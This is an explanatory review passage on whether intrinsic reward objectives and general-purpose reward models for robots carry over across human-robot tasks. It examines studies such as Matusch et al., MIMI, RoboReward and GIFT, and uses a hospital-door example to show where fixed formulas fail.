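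## Do intrinsic objectives generalise across different human-robot tasks?

A hospital might want the same robot to greet visitors, pass patients in the corridor and hand people cups. With hand-coded rewards, an engineer would have to write a separate reward for each job. An intrinsic objective could in principle cover all three, since its formula contains nothing specific to any of them. Whether it does in practice depends partly on what we expect to carry over from one job to the next.

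### Formula, estimator and policy

Three different things could carry over:

- **The formula.** Designers use the same definition in the new task, such as a reward for correct predictions, and train everything else again.
- **The estimator.** The trained model that calculates the score, such as a network that predicts people's responses, also works in the new task.
- **The policy.** The robot's learned behaviour works in the new task as it is.

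An intrinsic reward formula can carry over to a new setting even when the network and policy trained with it do not. Suppose a robot at a hospital reception desk earns reward for predicting whether visitors will shake its hand, and nine in ten do. The hospital then moves it to an infection ward where nobody shakes hands. The formula still makes sense there because people's responses are very predictable, but the robot's network keeps predicting handshakes and is nearly always wrong, and its policy keeps offering a hand. After retraining, the network predicts correctly and the robot may learn to wave instead.

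Most of the published evidence is about reusing an objective's formula, rather than the trained network that estimates it. MIMI used the same mutual information score for a mouse and for hand gestures, but it trained new networks for every interface. A network that takes in two mouse coordinates could not accept four finger distances. SACSoN's real-world data on people came only from university offices, and its successor learned again in each place where it worked. Researchers have tried few estimators on a second task. One is the network that read viewers' faces, which was trained on reactions to a taxi and then ranked a robot arm's movements.

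Even a formula may fail in a larger version of the same task. AvE, for example, did worse than random help in grids with more blocks. A policy can also carry over for a bad reason, such as when a robot has learned to wait, which it can do in any task.

Scoring behaviour is also easier than producing it. An objective might rank existing robots sensibly, yet a robot trained to maximise it could find behaviour that none of them showed. Two large studies have tested whether intrinsic scores rank behaviour well across several tasks.

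### Three objectives in four video games

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded agents playing three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and doing a wood-chopping task in Minecraft, then scored each agent on several measures. Seven agents played each Atari game and five played Minecraft, for a total of 26 agent-game combinations and 2.1 billion recorded steps. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one learned from the game's own reward. The rest learned from curiosity rewards, with or without the game's reward.

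The researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, then counted how often each image and action led to each next image. From these counts they calculated three intrinsic objectives:

- **Input entropy:** how varied the images were that the agent saw.
- **Information gain:** how much the agent could have learned about which actions lead where.
- **Empowerment:** the agent's effective empowerment over the next image, computed one step ahead.

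They compared these with the game's reward and with similarity to human players, measured as the number of distinct images that both the agent and the humans reached divided by the number that either reached.

| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity to human players | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant. Input entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with human similarity than the game's reward did, which had a correlation of 0.67. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for designing agents that behave like human players.

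The results also look consistent within each game. Three objectives, two comparisons and four games give 24 correlations, of which 23 were positive and one was 0.00. The table gives the lowest and highest for the three objectives:

| Game | With the game's reward | With human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.48 to 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Seaquest | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.90 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.00 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
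| Minecraft | 0.59 to 0.98 | 0.74 to 0.89 |

With only five or seven agents per game, none of these correlations is statistically significant by itself, as the researchers acknowledge. More seriously, the agent that did nothing came last on almost every measure, and one such agent can produce a positive correlation even if the others show none. Recalculating the 18 Atari correlations from the published values without this agent makes nine of them negative. In Seaquest, the correlation between empowerment and human similarity falls from 0.44 to about −0.7. The negative values are also unreliable because they come from only six agents, but the 23 positive results mostly show that these objectives can distinguish an agent that plays from one that doesn't. The idle agents probably inflate the combined correlations too, since they make up four of the 26 combinations.

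That distinction can be misleading for a robot near people. The idle agent had zero empowerment in every game, but doing nothing is sometimes the most considerate thing a robot can do.

The result also depends on which of two ways the researchers used to calculate the same idea, information gain. Their main version counts each transition once, however often the agent repeats it. When they counted every repetition, the correlation with the game's reward fell from 0.49 to −0.44, and the correlation with human similarity fell from 0.79 to −0.36. The researchers argue that counting each transition once suits these games because an action nearly always has the same result, so repeating it teaches the agent nothing. That argument may not hold for a robot that greets people, because people don't always respond in the same way.

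Nobody shared a space with these agents, and "human similarity" measures how far the game images they reached overlapped with those human players reached, not how the agents would treat people. The overlap was small, at most 3.5% in Breakout and 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge, although the agents' recordings were hundreds of times longer than the humans', which limits the possible overlap. The study is useful evidence that a general formula can be calculated in very different games, but it didn't test whether maximising the formula would make a robot pleasant to be near.

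### MIMI's score in five sets of recordings

Before using MIMI to train interfaces, Reddy and colleagues checked its score on recordings of real people from four earlier projects. The recordings cover five domains and over 540,000 time steps. In each domain, people had used at least two interfaces, usually an ordinary one and one that adapted to help them.

| Domain | How people gave commands | What counted as success | Which later state the score used |
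|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Eye gaze | The interface picked the intended button out of eight | The next one |
| Light switch | Eye gaze | A simulated arm got close to the switch | The next one |
| Bottle | Eye gaze | A simulated arm opened the right door and reached the bottle | The last one |
| Lunar lander, corrected controls | Arrow keys | The craft landed between the flags without crashing | The next one |
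| Lunar lander, learned copilot | Arrow keys | The same | The last one |

The score predicted success in four of the five domains, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. For typing, the correlation was 0.45, based on 12 people who each used an interface in three phases.

With bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.43 means that in a random pair of cases, the one with the higher score is also the more successful one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough for screening many candidate interfaces when nobody can say what the user wants, but not for deciding which of two prostheses a particular person should take home.

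The correlation also mixes differences between interfaces with differences between people. Each data point is one person using one interface, so a skilled player may have both a high score and a high success rate with every interface. A search for better interfaces needs a score that detects differences between interfaces for the same person. Reddy and colleagues also averaged over people and found that the interface with the highest score was the most successful in all five domains. That is encouraging, but where there are only two interfaces, the score would pick the right one half the time by chance.

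In the domain shown in the table's last column, the score at first had a strong negative correlation with success when the player used the learned copilot, because the copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. The player had less influence over the next moment but more over the rest of the game, since the craft was still flying. When the researchers measured the player's effect on the final state instead, the correlation became positive. They chose this setting after seeing the result, so this domain is weak evidence for the score.

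It also shows how little the task alone determines the right setting. The last two rows describe the same game with the same keys and differ only in the kind of assistance. Reddy and colleagues say the choice of time span is the main limit on how general their method is, because the designer has to know whether a user's command is about the next moment or the end of the attempt. For example, a wheelchair user might push the joystick to avoid a child in the next moment or to reach the lift at the end of the trip.

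### Where the hand design went

The experiments with each objective cover a narrow range of tasks. The table leaves out ordinary training settings such as learning rates.

| Objective | Tasks tried | Real or simulated people | Parts set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable responses (the greeting Pepper) | Greeting | Real | Three events to predict, four actions, the penalty for mistakes |
| Predictive information (the rolling toy) | None; people nudged or blocked it | Real | Which sensors it used, how fast it changed |
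| Little counterfactual perturbation (SACSoN) | Driving past people in offices | Real | The stopped robot as baseline, eight steps, a personal-space distance, two main weights |
| A person's empowerment (AvE) | Moving blocks, landing a simulated craft | Simulated for the blocks, both for the craft | The weight on empowerment, the number and length of simulations, a reward for landing |
| A person's effective empowerment (ESR) | Moving blocks, cooking in a game | Simulated | The state description, the discount factor, whom to help |
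| Informative commands (MIMI) | Moving a cursor, landing a simulated craft | Real | The state description, the time span, the form of the interface |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so these objectives still need hand design, though some of it has moved. For the Pepper, it moved mainly into the list of events. In SACSoN and AvE, much of it remains in the weights. In MIMI, it moved into the description of the state, which determines what counts as an effect. For the recorded lander games, Reddy and colleagues described the state by the craft's horizontal position alone. A command that slows the craft's fall hardly changes that position, so it adds little to the score. In their own experiment with hand gestures, they also included the craft's height and tilt.

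Moving the design work can still be worthwhile. An engineer who chooses sensors and a time span once for twenty tasks does less work than one who tunes four weights for each task, and choices about sensors may be less likely to go wrong than a guess about how much weight to give a metre of distance. Experiments would need to show whether one set of choices is enough for all the tasks. A direct test would take an objective that works for one kind of encounter, such as greeting, and use it for another, such as handing over a cup, without changing any of the settings in the last column. None of the experiments in the table did this with a robot and people in the same room.

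### One door, three answers

The best argument that intrinsic objectives generalise is that their formulas don't depend on a particular task. Mutual information between a person's actions and later states is defined for a kitchen, a wheelchair or a computer game, so a designer doesn't have to foresee where the robot will be used. Some objectives also cover more than their names suggest. Empowerment gives a robot a reason to keep out of people's way as well as to assist them, because a robot that blocks a corridor reduces the number of places they can reach.

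The argument against generalisation is that different tasks call for different effects on people. A robot should get a response when it greets someone, but usually not when it passes them. An assistant should leave a person able to do more, but handing someone a full cup occupies one of their hands and makes it harder for them to open doors.

Suppose a man carrying a tray walks towards a closed door in a hospital. He can't open it with his hands full, so he will turn into a side passage. A robot beside the door could open it for him. If it does, he is equally likely to go either way, and whenever he goes through the door he ends up 2 m from where he would have been:

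| Measure | Robot leaves the door shut | Robot opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of predicting his route | 100% | 50% |
| Average squared change to his path | 0 m² | 2 m² |
| His effective empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Objectives that reward predictable responses or penalise influence favour the shut door, while an objective that rewards the man's control over what happens favours the open one.

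Which of them is right depends on what is behind the door. The robot should open the door if it leads to a ward where patients are waiting for lunch, but not if a patient is washing behind it, and the numbers in the table are the same in both cases.

A designer could combine the objectives by giving the robot the man's empowerment in bits minus $w$ times the change to his path. Opening the door then scores $1 - 2w$ and leaving it shut scores 0, so the robot opens it if $w$ is below 0.5. That is right for lunch and wrong for the patient who is washing, while a weight above 0.5 is right for the patient and wrong for lunch. No fixed weight works for both. The robot would need a different weight for each situation, or another term for privacy, and either one brings back task-specific design. (Matusch and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with one of their other two objectives, because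 it seems to measure something different. They leave open how to weight them.)

It seems right that no single rule covers every door, and that people also rely on knowing what rooms are for. A defender of intrinsic objectives could say this in reply, but would then be conceding that the robot needs knowledge from outside the formula, either from a person who explains what the room is for or from a model that has learned about many rooms and tasks.

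### Reward models trained on many tasks

A general-purpose reward model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction and scores how well the robot did. One trained network is meant to work for new tasks, so evaluating these models tests whether an estimator carries over from one task to another. Research on intrinsic objectives has mostly not tested this.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on about 45,000 examples, scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (a perfect result). Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or by pairing the full video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Without these extra examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

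They then compared 22 models on 2,831 episodes with 14 types of robot. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, but no model did well everywhere. On one set of recordings of a two-armed robot, the error of that same model was 1.39. (The competing models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

The most informative test used a real arm that learned two unfamiliar tasks from different rewards. The figures are success rates over 20 trials:

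| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person who marked each success | 75% | 90% |

So a reward model can teach a robot a task that is new to both, though not yet as well as a person can. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar model on more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms. The model learns to estimate progress in successful attempts and to identify the better of two attempts, so it can also learn from failures that nobody has scored. Its training includes videos played backwards, as examples of a robot undoing its work. In scenes from outside the training data, it distinguished successful attempts from poor ones 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier models. In each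 kind of test, robots that learned using the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative.

Both models cover object-handling tasks and score progress on the instruction. RoboReward's scale rates only the final state, so a robot that swings its arm past someone's face while reaching for a drawer still gets a 5 as long as the drawer ends up open.

### Carrying a person's intent to new objects

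Another way to generalise is to learn a reward from one person and work out what it implies for things the robot has never seen. A robot that has watched somebody pack a paintbrush may learn to pack paintbrushes, when the person wanted art supplies. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to close this gap:

1. The robot learns an ordinary reward from demonstrations.
2. The language model compares the demonstrations with movements the person did not prefer, and describes the intent behind the difference, such as "pack art supplies".
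3. When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it matters for that intent. If so, the robot treats it as the matching object from training. If not, the robot treats it as a distraction.
4. The robot applies the old reward to this translated scene.

Modelling clay is therefore equivalent to a paintbrush if the intent is to pack art supplies, but not if it is to set aside things for painting. A toothbrush is not equivalent to a paintbrush under either intent, although the two have similar names and shapes.

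Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with a simulated arm on four tabletop tasks and more than 50 objects new to the robot. They measured how often the reward gave the higher score to the preferred movement in a pair, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better at carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that was not given the intent. In a smaller test with demonstrations from a real arm, GIFT also favoured the right objects.

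In the simulation, the preferences came from a programmed reward, so they were more consistent than most people's. The robot also received the names of the objects instead of having to recognise them. Amin and colleagues point out that the language model may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is unsure. These limitations could matter a great deal around people. For example, if demonstrations show a robot arm keeping hot drinks away from a nurse, the intent could be "avoid staff" or "avoid anyone who could get burned", but only the second would protect a visiting child.

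For the closed door, this approach has an advantage over a fixed formula, because a person can demonstrate that bathroom doors should stay shut and the robot may apply this to other private rooms. But the intent still comes from a person, so GIFT extends teaching to more situations without replacing it.

### A new reward for each task, with less work

A third route accepts that every task needs its own reward and tries to make that reward cheap. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose that a robot compare the end of each attempt with the ends of successful demonstrations. The score is

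$$s = e^{-d/\tau}$$

where $d$ is the average squared distance to the most similar successful images, as the robot's own vision network represents them, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls. An attempt that looks exactly like a success scores 1, and one at a distance of $\tau$ scores 0.37.

The reward is "intrinsic" only in that the robot's own perception computes it, since people still specify each task through instructions and demonstrations. The researchers have only proposed this reward so far and have not measured whether it improves on their existing arm, which learned by imitation and put a cube into a container in 28 of 50 trials (56%). An obvious risk is that the reward may count a cube held just above the container as inside it, because the two look much alike. The researchers plan to test such near misses.

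In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write the reward from a few minutes of successful and failed demonstrations. The reward is a program that distinguishes success from failure. For inserting a pin into a hole, it checks how the pin lines up in the image, the height of the gripper and the force on it. People review the program once, and the agents then improve the robot's policy without further help. The resulting policies reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as filling a pin box and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight retries per attempt.

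This weakens one argument for intrinsic objectives, since a general method of writing rewards could save as much work as a general reward. The method works well for pins because anyone can see whether a pin is in its hole. A few minutes of video might also show whether a robot collides with people or avoids them, but not whether the people it avoided felt comfortable.

### Reward models with people in view

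Robots that work around people still rely heavily on rewards written for their specific tasks. *SocialNav* says that its reward uses hand-crafted rules, and suggests richer signals from vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, as a next step. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) describes a kitchen robot that is rewarded for putting things where they belong, finishing the meal, and picking up fragile things before a person can drop them. The last of these rewards the robot for acting in the person's place, which an empowerment objective would often discourage.

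A general reward model could include such concerns if somebody puts them into words. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models need examples of bad behaviour, gives a template for asking a model to score a robot from 0 to 100. It includes instructions to consider the user's preferences and give low scores for unsafe behaviour, with room for descriptions of task-specific failures. These descriptions serve the same purpose as the terms in a hand-coded reward, but they are easier to write because nobody has to choose a weight. A failure that nobody thought to describe may still go unpenalised.

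The model must also recognise the failure when it happens. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models could tell if a robot was safely clear of people and objects, about to touch something, or already touching it. The best score on either of two tasks was 56% (F1 averaged over the possible answers), compared with 74% for an expert human on the same clips. The models were better at judging contact with a person than contact with the surroundings, which is preferable to the reverse. But whether a robot has hit something is a physical question with a definite answer, and a reward model for the hospital would also have to detect that someone had stepped back because the robot made them nervous.
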